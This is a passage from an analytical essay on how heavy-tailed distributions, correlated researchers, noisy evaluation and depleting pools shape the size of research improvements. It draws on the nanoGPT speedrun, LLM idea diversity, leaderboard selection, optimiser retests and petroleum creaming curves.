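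The heavy tail in the full sample comes mostly from mixing two periods. The first 20 steps average 0.137 and the last 20 average 0.0125, about a tenth as much. All 18 steps above 0.04 date from January 2025 or earlier. Within each period, the standard deviation is a little below the mean, as one might expect from an exponential or slightly thinner tail, but in the full sample it is 39% above the mean. An analyst who ignored the dates would conclude that large improvements are still fairly likely, even though none of the last 20 steps exceeded 0.04.

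### What a list of records leaves out

The speedrun list is not a random sample of improvements, because it leaves out failed attempts, its improvements come from more than one distribution, and its entries do not each represent a single attempt.

METR (2026) warns of survivorship bias, since the list contains only ideas that worked. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) reports that the three students behind one entry tried a couple of dozen changes, most of which made training worse, before finding one that cut the record from about 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. Prime Intellect released about 10,000 run logs from AI agents working on the speedrun. Because the list omits failures, we can't use it to estimate how often an attempt produces a 5% improvement, but the omission doesn't by itself distort the shape of the tail above 5%.

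Bundling distorts the estimated tail. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time that each of 16 changes saved. It lists three of the changes under a single submission and spreads another over four submissions. The most extreme case is the competition's second track, for a model of 350 million parameters. Its first new record cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes by scaling up methods from the smaller track. None of the next six records in GitHub's list saved more than 5%. A tail fitted to those seven steps would be extremely heavy because one entry contains many earlier discoveries.

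METR finds that the first 20 records were mostly imports or adaptations of published techniques, and that only one was an invention, the Muon rule for adjusting a model's weights. A third of the later records were inventions. The large early steps are therefore poor evidence about the size of new discoveries, because they partly measure how far the starting code was behind published research.

Even with a complete list that records each improvement separately, how to estimate the tail depends on how attempts produce improvements. If each attempt multiplies the current speed by a random factor from a fixed distribution, the log speed-ups above a threshold are a fair sample of that distribution's tail. If each attempt instead draws a whole training method from a fixed distribution, each improvement is an excess over a different level, the previous record, and pooling the improvements makes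 sense only if the tail is exponential.

With draws from a fixed normal distribution, the k-th record lies roughly √(2k) standard deviations above the mean, so the average step over records 22 to 41 would be about half the average over records 2 to 21. It was actually about a tenth, so a thin tail alone is a poor explanation for the fall in step size. The early imports account for some of the difference, and contributors may also have become more willing to submit small changes.

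Since then, the average step has stopped shrinking. METR counts 77 records by March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes. If the timing rules did not change again, the 36 records after number 41 averaged a log speed-up of 0.014, slightly more than the 20 before them, and they arrived almost twice as fast. More frequent discoveries seem to have left the average improvement unchanged, but measurement limits how small a recorded improvement can be. djdumpling found that the loss varied by about 0.0014 between identical runs, and treated average effects smaller than that as undetectable. In the same tests, skipping 30 training steps saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.0038, so an undetectable change in loss corresponds to up to about 0.6 seconds, or 0.8% of the training time. Changes to the learning method that save less time than this will rarely reach the list, though faster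 code can produce smaller records because time is measured more precisely than loss.

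## Correcting for researchers who try similar things

The calculations so far treat a thousand teams as a thousand independent draws, but real teams often have the same idea. We can measure how much this overlap lowers the expected best result by using the effective number of draws, which is the number of independent draws that would give the same expected best as N correlated ones.

Results can depend on each other in at least three ways. The first is exact duplication, where two teams try the same change and the second attempt adds nothing. If a thousand teams try only 400 different changes, and good changes are no more likely to be repeated than bad ones, the effective number of attempts is 400. The second is a shared component, such as a flaw in code that all the teams use, which raises or lowers everyone's results together. The third is clustering, where attempts within a group are similar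 but the groups have little to do with each other.

### A component that everyone shares

Suppose draws are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. We can write each draw as

X_i = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · Y_i,

where Z is the shared component, Y_i is the individual component, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. Since Z is the same for everyone, the best draw is the one with the largest Y_i:

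M_N = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · max(Y₁, …, Y_N).

Z averages zero, so the expected best is √(1 − ρ) times the expected best of N independent draws. The latter grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so the expected best is roughly √(2(1 − ρ) ln N) = √(2 ln(N^(1 − ρ))). The effective number of draws is therefore roughly N^(1 − ρ).

For N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.5, this formula gives 100, which is too low. The expected best of 10,000 independent draws is 3.85, and correlation lowers it to √0.5 times that, or about 2.72. About 190 independent draws would have the same expected best. One can find this number from the exact integral for the expected best, which Cook (2022) sets out in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, or more simply from the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, which works for n from 2 to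 100 million.

With a million draws and the same correlation, the effective number is about 2,000, so a hundredfold increase in draws raises it only about tenfold. Jones uses a similar exponent in his growth model. R researchers evaluate new ingredients at a rate proportional to R^λ, and λ is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.

The shared component shifts the current best and any new result by the same amount, so it doesn't change how often records occur. The size of the next improvement depends only on the individual components. With ρ = 0.5, these have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the expected next improvement after 10,000 draws is 0.17, rather than the 0.24 expected if the draws were independent. The effective number of draws, 190, gives the right expected best but overstates the next improvement at 0.32. Whenever a shared component adds to everyone's result, the tail of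 the individual component determines whether having more researchers shrinks the next improvement.

Adding researchers cannot average out a bad shared component Z, but a field can draw Z more than once. If the 10,000 researchers split into ten groups of 1,000, each with its own independent Z, the expected best rises from 2.72 to about 3.45, equivalent to 2,100 independent draws.

### Clusters and the extremal index

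For clusters, the useful quantity is the extremal index, θ, which M. R. Leadbetter named. For a high level u and a long series of draws,

Pr(M_N ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(θN),

so the best of N draws behaves like the best of θN independent ones. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) interprets θ as the reciprocal of the expected size of a cluster of extreme results. If results above a high level come in groups of ten on average, θ is 0.1 and 10,000 draws count as 1,000. Leadbetter (1982), in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, found that under general conditions such clustering leaves the type of limit law unchanged. Clustering therefore can't turn a thin tail into a Pareto one.

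Only similarity among the very best results lowers θ. Teams may get nearly identical ordinary results and still make their breakthroughs separately. Simeon Berman proved in 1964 that θ = 1 for normally distributed draws if the correlation between draws n places apart fades faster than 1/ln n. The maximum then has the same limiting distribution as for independent draws. *Measures of Serial Extremal Dependence and Their Estimation* (2013) notes that even some series with long-range dependence meet this condition.

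This happens because when a normal draw is extreme, its neighbour tends to be less so, and the gap widens at higher levels. If two draws have a correlation of 0.9 and one exceeds the one-in-a-thousand level, the other does too about 44% of the time. At the one-in-a-million level, this falls to about 26%. Because the decline is slow, strong local correlation still lowers the expected best result in a search of realistic size. The result doesn't apply to a component that everyone shares, because that correlation never fades. With heavy tails, clusters can persist at any level, since one enormous shared success can lift every result that depends on it.

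### What lost draws cost under each tail

Suppose duplication or clustering reduces a million draws to the equivalent of a thousand independent draws. With a normal tail, the expected best falls by a third. With a Pareto tail, it falls by a factor of 1,000^(1/α), which is 10 for α = 3 and about 32 for α = 2.

The table shows how few effective draws would still give half the expected best of a million, for the same distributions as before.

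| Distribution | Effective draws that give half the expected best of a million |
|---|---|
| Normal | About 80 |
| Exponential | About 750 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | About 40,000 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 250,000 |

Redundancy therefore does harm mainly when the tail is heavy. Adding researchers reduces the size of the next improvement if the tail is normal and increases it if the tail is Pareto, but both effects are weaker when the researchers duplicate each other's work than when they work independently.

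### Repeats among human ideas

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured how often people working separately have the same idea. They collected 1,368 ideas from five groups of students studying innovation or product development. One group proposed new businesses, such as a service that would seat single people together on aeroplanes. Other students then read lists of about 80 ideas and marked those that were "identical or essentially identical".

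Kornish and Ulrich borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish. If a lake holds T fish and every fish is equally likely to be caught, n catches with each fish released afterwards will include on average about

T(1 − e^(−n/T))

different fish. The more repeats there are, the smaller T must be. In one group, 290 ideas for student products included 271 different ones, which implies a T of about 2,100. Across the five groups, between 87% and 96% of the ideas were different, and T ranged from about 1,100 for classroom technologies to 2,700 for web products. On these figures, duplication hardly matters for a few hundred attempts but becomes severe after several thousand.

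The estimates depend heavily on what counts as the same idea. The estimates above treat two ideas as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw the pair called them identical. If the threshold is 50%, the number of different ideas among the classroom group's 311 falls from 271 to 216, and T falls from 1,100 to about 400. The assumption that every idea is equally likely matters much less. When Kornish and Ulrich replaced it with the observed frequencies, T rose by no more than about 10%.

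They also found that ideas with more near-copies received higher ratings. If this holds for research, repeats are more common among the best ideas, so the overall share of different ideas overstates the fraction of draws that count. But the raters were fellow students, who may have rated ideas higher just because they were familiar.

### Repeats among AI ideas

Early results for language models looked much worse. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model generated 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, and only about 200 per topic were not duplicates. The number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off, so generating more would have added little.

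The method probably exaggerates the repetition. It converts each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and counts the idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeds 0.8. Suppose one in a thousand pairs of different ideas exceeds this threshold. If the comparisons were independent, a new idea compared with 2,000 earlier ones would have an 86% chance of being wrongly counted as a duplicate. The gap from human ideas is also uncertain. By Kornish and Ulrich's formula, 4,000 ideas would include about 1,800 different student products, but only about 400 different classroom technologies under the looser definition.

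In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real users. They drew 50 responses per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

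Similarity scores this high partly reflect the shared request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for the shared request.

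Counting ideas directly also shows strong concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor used only 11 different comparisons. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the river is a very old human metaphor for it. They tried to collect human responses as a baseline, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

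There is some evidence that people differ more than language models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Random picking is too low a baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting to anyone. But agreement was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even from different companies.

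Their simulation of hiring gives something close to an effective number of draws. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% would have been left out. Six independent firms would have left out 18%, so in this respect the 20 firms were equivalent to about six independent ones. Some of the agreement was probably justified, because some applicants suited no job. A research company that lets AI agents decide which ideas are worth testing similarly risks having every agent reject the same good idea.

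### Many copies of one model

Copies of one model have the same training, and therefore the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. They differ only in their instructions, in what they have seen during the task and in the randomness of their responses. If the quality of their results had a correlation of 0.9, the best of a million normal draws would be about as good, on average, as the best of ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about as good as the best of 2,000. We can't tell from the studies above which correlation is closer to the true one, because they measure how similar the ideas or answers are, not how correlated their quality is.

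In the attempts at Erdős's conjectures, most of GPT-6 Astra's successes were on just two problems, which is consistent with a strong shared component. But some problems would be easy or hard for any system, so the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of using one model.

Exact duplication is the easiest of the three kinds of dependence to fix. Kornish and Ulrich's students repeated each other because nobody could see what the others had proposed. Copies of a model can share a list of everything they have tried, or each take a different part of the problem. This avoids repeated experiments, but the copies will still miss any promising idea that none of them would propose.

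### Restoring variety with prompts and mixed models

Different instructions change the wording of a model's responses more than the ideas in them. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. They measured variety by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the responses' embeddings vary. The poet instruction raised effective rank from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all 15 models. The most common idea's share of the responses that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant.

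Changing how a model picks its words seems to help even less. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

None of these tests shows that the additional responses are good, and variety helps a search for the best result only if it includes good ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying out one idea from either an expert or a language model. Reviewers had earlier rated language models' ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, but after the researchers carried them out, the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

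Mixing models looks somewhat more promising, but the evidence for it is weak. The effective rank is 43.7 for all 15 models pooled and 17.4 for one model, but the pooled figure covers 750 responses rather than 50, and more responses alone can raise the measure. Kim and colleagues conclude that using several models is "not a panacea". They also find that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which suggests mixing could become less useful as models improve.

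Even partial differences between models could be valuable. In the earlier example, splitting 10,000 researchers into ten groups with independent shared components raised the effective number of draws from 190 to 2,100. If those components instead had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the effective number would be roughly 750, still about four times as many as with one group.

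## Correcting for noisy evaluation of results

A thousand teams trying a thousand different changes may still adopt the wrong one, because they see test scores rather than true quality. The change with the highest score was probably lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

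*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decisions between uncertain options. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate of their value has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will expect a value of 0.85 on average and get zero. The effect shrinks slowly as the true values move further apart. In 2007, Smith and Winkler published corrected figures for three options whose true values are two units apart. The best option then has the highest estimate 92% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate still exceeds its true value by 0.21 on average, four times what they first reported.

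Picking the draw with the highest score is still the right choice if all the tests are equally accurate. But the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that it is a mistake to trust that score as an estimate of the draw's true quality.

### The normal case

Suppose true quality V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each test adds an independent normal error X with the same mean and standard deviation. The score V + X then has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 1,000 scores averages √2 × 3.24, or about 4.6. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The winner's true quality therefore averages about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the tests had no error.

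More generally, let σ_V and σ_X be the standard deviations of quality and noise, and let m be the average quality of all candidates. The expected true value of a candidate with score u is

m + h²(u − m), where h² = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²).

The factor h² is the share of score variation that comes from real differences in quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies this shrinkage formula to AI systems that propose and test their own improvements. The paper identifies the formula with the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

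| Candidates, each tested once | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value with exact evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, but so does the true value of the winner. With noise of this size, picking the winner from a thousand draws yields about the same true value, on average, as picking it from 56 exactly evaluated ones.

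### False records

After a thousand draws, the next candidate to beat the best score does so by about 0.40 on average. Half of that margin is noise, so the expected true improvement is 0.20, compared with 0.28 under exact evaluation. Because the sum of normal quality and normal noise is also normal, the true improvement still shrinks very slowly as draws accumulate, but from a lower starting point.

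Any single record is unreliable evidence of improvement. In this example, the new record holder is truly better than the old one only about 58% of the time. Noise doesn't make records rarer, so a thousand tests of one unchanged method would still produce seven or eight records.

The problem is worse when most proposed changes are harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard deviation of the noise. It passes a single test about 16% of the time. When it does, its score overstates its value by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so a loss of 1 looks like a gain of 0.53. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments and keeps every change that scores better will collect some harmful ones. Karpathy's trial of his agent's 20 changes on a larger model was a useful check because it gave them a fresh test.

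### More candidates or better tests

Averaging k tests of the same candidate divides the noise variance by k. But with 1,000 tests in total, more tests per candidate means fewer candidates. In the normal example, the winner's expected true value is √(k/(k + 1)) times the expected best of 1,000/k draws evaluated without noise.

| Tests per candidate | Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
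|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 500 | 3.72 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 250 | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.63 | 2.39 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

Testing each of 250 candidates four times finds a better change than testing each of 1,000 candidates once, but the highest score is much lower. A company that judged its research groups by their best reported score would reward the worse procedure.

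The best split depends on how noisy the tests are. With half the noise standard deviation, one test per candidate would be best, and with twice the standard deviation, about ten tests on each of 100 candidates would be best.

Testing in two rounds works better than any equal split. Suppose the teams test 800 candidates once, give the top 20 another ten tests each, and choose the one with the highest average over all 11. This also takes 1,000 tests, and the winner has a true value of about 2.9.

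The number of candidates matters more if quality has a Pareto tail. With α = 2, going from 1,000 candidates to 250 halves the expected best from 56 to 28, a far larger loss than normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 would cause.

### Heavy-tailed noise and heavy-tailed quality

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful when people make it their target. Whether this happens to test scores depends on the tails of the distributions of quality and noise. When both are normal, a very high score usually comes from a moderately large amount of each, because an extreme value of either alone is much less likely. When the tails are heavy, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from either quality or noise.

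Selecting for higher scores ends up selecting only noise if three conditions hold:

1. V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
2. X is subexponential. For two independent copies of X, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x)/Pr(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows, which means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them nearly always accounts for it alone. If errors can be negative, the definition also requires Pr(X > x + 1)/Pr(X > x) to tend to 1.
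3. For some p above 1, t^p × Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) tends to zero as t grows.

The expected quality of a candidate that scores at least t, E[V | V + X ≥ t], then tends to E[V], so in the limit the winner is no better on average than a candidate picked at random. Lognormal and Pareto errors meet the second condition, and normally distributed quality then meets the third. If both quality and errors have Pareto tails, the third condition requires the exponent for quality to exceed that for errors by more than 1.

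In the opposite case, Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) tends to zero, as it does for normal noise. If V is independent of X and has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the expected value of V grows without bound as the required score rises. Exponential noise lies between the two cases and meets neither set of conditions.

A few faulty tests are enough to cause the first problem. Suppose one test in a thousand has a bug that adds an error of at least 20, with a Pareto tail (α = 1), while the rest have normal noise as before. A candidate with a faulty test beats every candidate without one. The winner's expected true value is 1.60 with 100 candidates, about 0.85 with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000, so a larger search finds a worse change. Averaging several tests doesn't solve this, because one huge error dominates the average. The median of three tests does much better if the faults are independent,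 since two of the three would have to be faulty to corrupt it.

Heavy-tailed noise can also lead an analyst who fits a tail to the scores to conclude that adding researchers makes the next improvement larger, when it actually makes it smaller. If quality is normal and noise is Pareto, the scores have a Pareto tail, so the measured improvements get larger as the search continues while the real ones disappear.

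By contrast, the winner's curse is mild when quality is Pareto-distributed and noise is normal. For α = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best of a thousand candidates has a quality of about 56 on average, and its score overstates this by less than 0.1.

The condition that errors be independent of quality matters too. Suppose quality is standard normal, and tests are exact except for candidates within one standard deviation of the average, whose errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the very highest scores then belong to these near-average candidates with large positive errors. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's expected quality approaches 1, so adding more candidates eventually stops helping, even though the errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

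Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same distinction in language models trained on human feedback, where a learned estimate of human approval replaces the test score. They show that penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, a common safeguard, does not solve the problem if the estimate's errors are heavy-tailed.

### Private testing on a leaderboard

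Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that shows users two anonymous responses, asks which is better, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

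They then submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Because the copies were identical, the 17-point gap is all luck, and it is unremarkable given that each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, in which case publishing the better version is a legitimate use of testing.

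The two sides disagree about how much selection inflates scores. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which cannot both be right for the same simulation. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it falls to zero as new votes arrive.

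Differences in noise can explain much of the disagreement. The best score among 50 equally good versions is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, so if luck alone produced the gain of 11 points, the noise had a standard deviation of about 5 points. For the identical copies it was about 10 points, if the published ranges are 95% intervals. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 20 points by luck. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

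Singh and colleagues also found that companies with more versions on the leaderboard collect more of its users' questions, which they can train on. When the share of such data in a fixed training budget rose from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Unlike a lucky score, this advantage would persist under new votes, because the model has become better at answering the leaderboard's questions.

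### Retesting claimed training speed-ups

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard one, and many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On the smaller models, the researchers adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then estimated how much more training text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and on the largest models the speedup was only about 1.1-fold.

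Most of the drop in speed-up from 2 to 1.4 comes from weak comparisons. Several earlier papers had used the same AdamW settings, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made training with AdamW up to twice as fast. The inventors had in effect compared the best of many settings for their own optimiser with a single setting for AdamW. The original paper on Soap, one of the new optimisers, tuned AdamW separately and claimed a speed-up of 1.4, close to the retest result.

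Lucky runs probably explain much less. For models with 124 million parameters, *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports losses of 3.370 ± 0.009 for AdamW and 3.305 ± 0.009 for Soap. If the gap of 0.065 corresponds to a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.4, an error of 0.009 corresponds to about 4%. Publishing the luckiest of several runs might therefore add several percent to a claimed speed-up, but it could not raise it from 1.4 to 2.

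The further decline from 1.4 to 1.1, if it is real, is an effect of scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times for Muon, Soap and a related optimiser from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the settings are scaled correctly with model size. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) finds that AdamW needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as much training text as Muon across most lengths of training. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones and checked the extrapolation with a full search for AdamW. If the extrapolation worked less well for the new optimisers, the comparison at 1.2 billion parameters was unfair to them.

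### Retests, held-out data and shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again, independently. In the normal example with a thousand candidates, the winner scores 4.6 on average the first time and 2.3 the second. The second test corrects the estimate of the winner's value but doesn't change which candidate was chosen. Retesting the top 20 also improves the choice, but the new winner's score is again partly due to luck, so an unbiased estimate requires one more test of that candidate.

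Held-out data serve the same purpose for benchmarks. Developers choose a model using one set of tasks and report its score on another set that they didn't use to choose it. The second set gradually loses its value as a safeguard if they check it each time and keep whichever model scores best on it.

Evaluating the winner on separate data may not help if the data contain nothing like it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts well on average and the analysts split their data properly, but none of the chosen option's predicted benefit is real. That option lies where data are sparse and the model's errors are large. AI researchers take a similar risk when they select a method on small models and assume it will work equally well on a much larger one.

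Corrections also cannot separate nearly equal candidates. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulates a 500-task benchmark with two models that solve 50% and 50.5% of tasks on average. The better model gets the higher score only about 56% of the time, and correcting the scores for inflation leaves the ranking almost as uncertain. A benchmark would need about 80,000 tasks for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

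Shrinkage requires an estimate of h², which can be estimated by testing every candidate twice, because the correlation between the two sets of scores equals h² if the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version of shrinkage, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose one for companies that use the same online experiments both to choose a change and to measure its effect.

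The right amount of shrinkage depends on the tails of the quality and noise distributions. With h² = 0.5, the normal formula shrinks a score of 56 to 28. If quality has a Pareto tail with α = 2 and the noise is normal, nearly all of the score is quality, so 28 is only about half the true quality of a real breakthrough. If quality is normal and one test in a thousand has the bug described earlier, a score of 56 almost certainly comes from the bug, and the best estimate of the candidate's quality is close to the average of all candidates.

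## Allowing for a pool of discoveries that runs down

In every calculation so far, researchers draw from the same distribution however much they have already found. Oil explorers, by contrast, can discover each field only once. Petroleum geologists have studied for decades how a fixed stock of fields of very unequal size runs down, and their methods also apply to a pool of research improvements.

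### Creaming curves

A creaming curve plots the total amount of oil discovered against the number of exploration wells. It usually rises steeply at first and then flattens, because explorers tend to find the large fields early. Companies drilled the first exploration well off Norway in 1966. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Resource Report Exploration 2018* (2018), about 70% of the oil and gas they had found by 2017 came from discoveries made by 1990. They made another 257 discoveries between 2000 and 2017. Johan Sverdrup alone contained 24% of the oil and gas in these discoveries, while the 175 smallest together contained 14%. The finds became smaller even though about half of the wells in untested prospects have struck oil in recent years.

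*Assessing Undiscovered Reserve Potential* reports the same sequence in 13 oil provinces, whether exploration lasted ten years or more than sixty. But the geologist Ian Longley points out in GEO EXPRO's *Serendipity maximisation* that someone who extends a creaming curve to predict another 500 million barrels cannot tell whether they will come from one large field or hundreds of tiny ones. To predict the largest remaining field, we need a model of how discovery depends on field size.

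### How size affects the order of discovery

J. J. Arps and T. G. Roberts published the first such model in 1958. As Drew, Schuenemeyer and colleagues (1980), in *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions*, describe it, the chance that one exploratory well finds a given field is

c × a/B,

where a is the area of the field, B is the search area and c is the efficiency of exploration. The efficiency is 1 if companies drill at random and higher if they choose their sites well. The chance that w wells all miss the field is then about

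e^(−c·a·w/B).

With an efficiency of 2 and a search area of 10,000 square miles, 3,000 wells would miss a field of 4.3 square miles 8% of the time and a field of 0.34 square miles 82% of the time.

Arps and Roberts sorted fields into size classes and treated each class separately. In 1975, Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt removed the classes in a model that Kaufman reviews in *Statistical Issues in the Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources* (1992). Each undiscovered field's chance of being found next is proportional to its size, and a field leaves the pool once it is found. Statisticians call this sampling in proportion to size without replacement. Suppose a pool contains one field of size 100, one of size 10 and ten of size 1. The first discovery is the largest field with probability 100/120, or 83%. If so, the second discovery is the field of size 10 with probability 50%.

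Giving each field its own exponential waiting time, with a rate proportional to its size, produces the same order of discovery. If size means area, this is the Arps–Roberts formula again.

Bloomfield and colleagues later replaced size with size to the power β. When β is 0, size has no effect and the order is random. As β increases, the order approaches a strict ranking from largest to smallest. In the example, the chance that the largest field comes first is 8% for β = 0, 83% for β = 1 and 99% for β = 2.

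Early discoveries are therefore a biased sample of the pool. If β is 1, they make a Pareto tail look heavier than it is, as selective reporting of large improvements does. Kaufman warns that the standard methods of fitting a distribution work only once explorers have found almost everything, when a forecast is no longer needed.

Meisner and Demirmen's creaming method (1981) explains the decline differently. As Kaufman describes it, they treat the pool as so large that it never runs down, and let β fall steadily as companies drill more wells. If the logarithm of field size is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of a discovery's size averages μ + βσ², which falls linearly with β. With σ = 1.5, a fall in β from 1 to 0 makes the typical discovery about nine times smaller.

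The two explanations can fit the same curve but have opposite implications for how many large fields are left. Few remain if the pool has run down, but plenty may remain if explorers have lost their ability to pick them out, though companies could then find them only by drilling more or less at random. A fall in the average size of AI improvements would be ambiguous in the same way.

### A test in the Denver basin

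Drew and colleagues tested a refined version of the Arps–Roberts model on the Denver basin, in Colorado and Wyoming. They measured effort by the area that the wells had ruled out, and they estimated a separate efficiency for each size class from the way its discovery rate changed. The share of a class still undiscovered is then

(1 − A/B)^c,

where A is the area ruled out so far.

By the end of 1957, for example, companies had found 34 fields of 2 to 4 million barrels and had searched 39% of the area. The efficiency for this class was about 2.6, so 28% of its fields should still have been undiscovered. That implies an original total of 47 fields, with 13 left to find.

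For the main test, Drew and colleagues used only the first 3,638 exploratory wells, drilled before 1956, to predict what the next 7,929 wells would find by 1974. The predicted and actual numbers of discoveries agreed closely in most size classes. But the test was favourable, because the basin has only one major oil-bearing layer and because they made the prediction in 1980, when they already knew how many wells companies had drilled. A real forecast would also have had to predict the amount of drilling.

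Exploration was two to four times as efficient as random drilling for the larger fields, and about equal to it for the smallest. Large fields were therefore easier to find both because they covered more ground and because geologists were better at guessing where they were.

### How exploration restarts

In 1969, the Union Pacific Railroad opened up about 4,400 square miles of almost unexplored land in the Denver basin. The area in which companies were willing to drill, which had hardly changed for a decade, then grew quickly until 1973. Drew and colleagues suggest that the new land may be why their model predicted slightly too little oil.

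Better technology and new ideas can also restart a curve in places that companies have already searched. The Johan Sverdrup oil field, discovered in 2010, lay in an area that earlier companies had licensed and given up. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate attributes such finds to better seismic data, information from more wells and new thinking. *The AAPG Century*, a review of giant fields since the nineteenth century, lists geological concepts, technology, price and access to land as influences on how often explorers find such fields.

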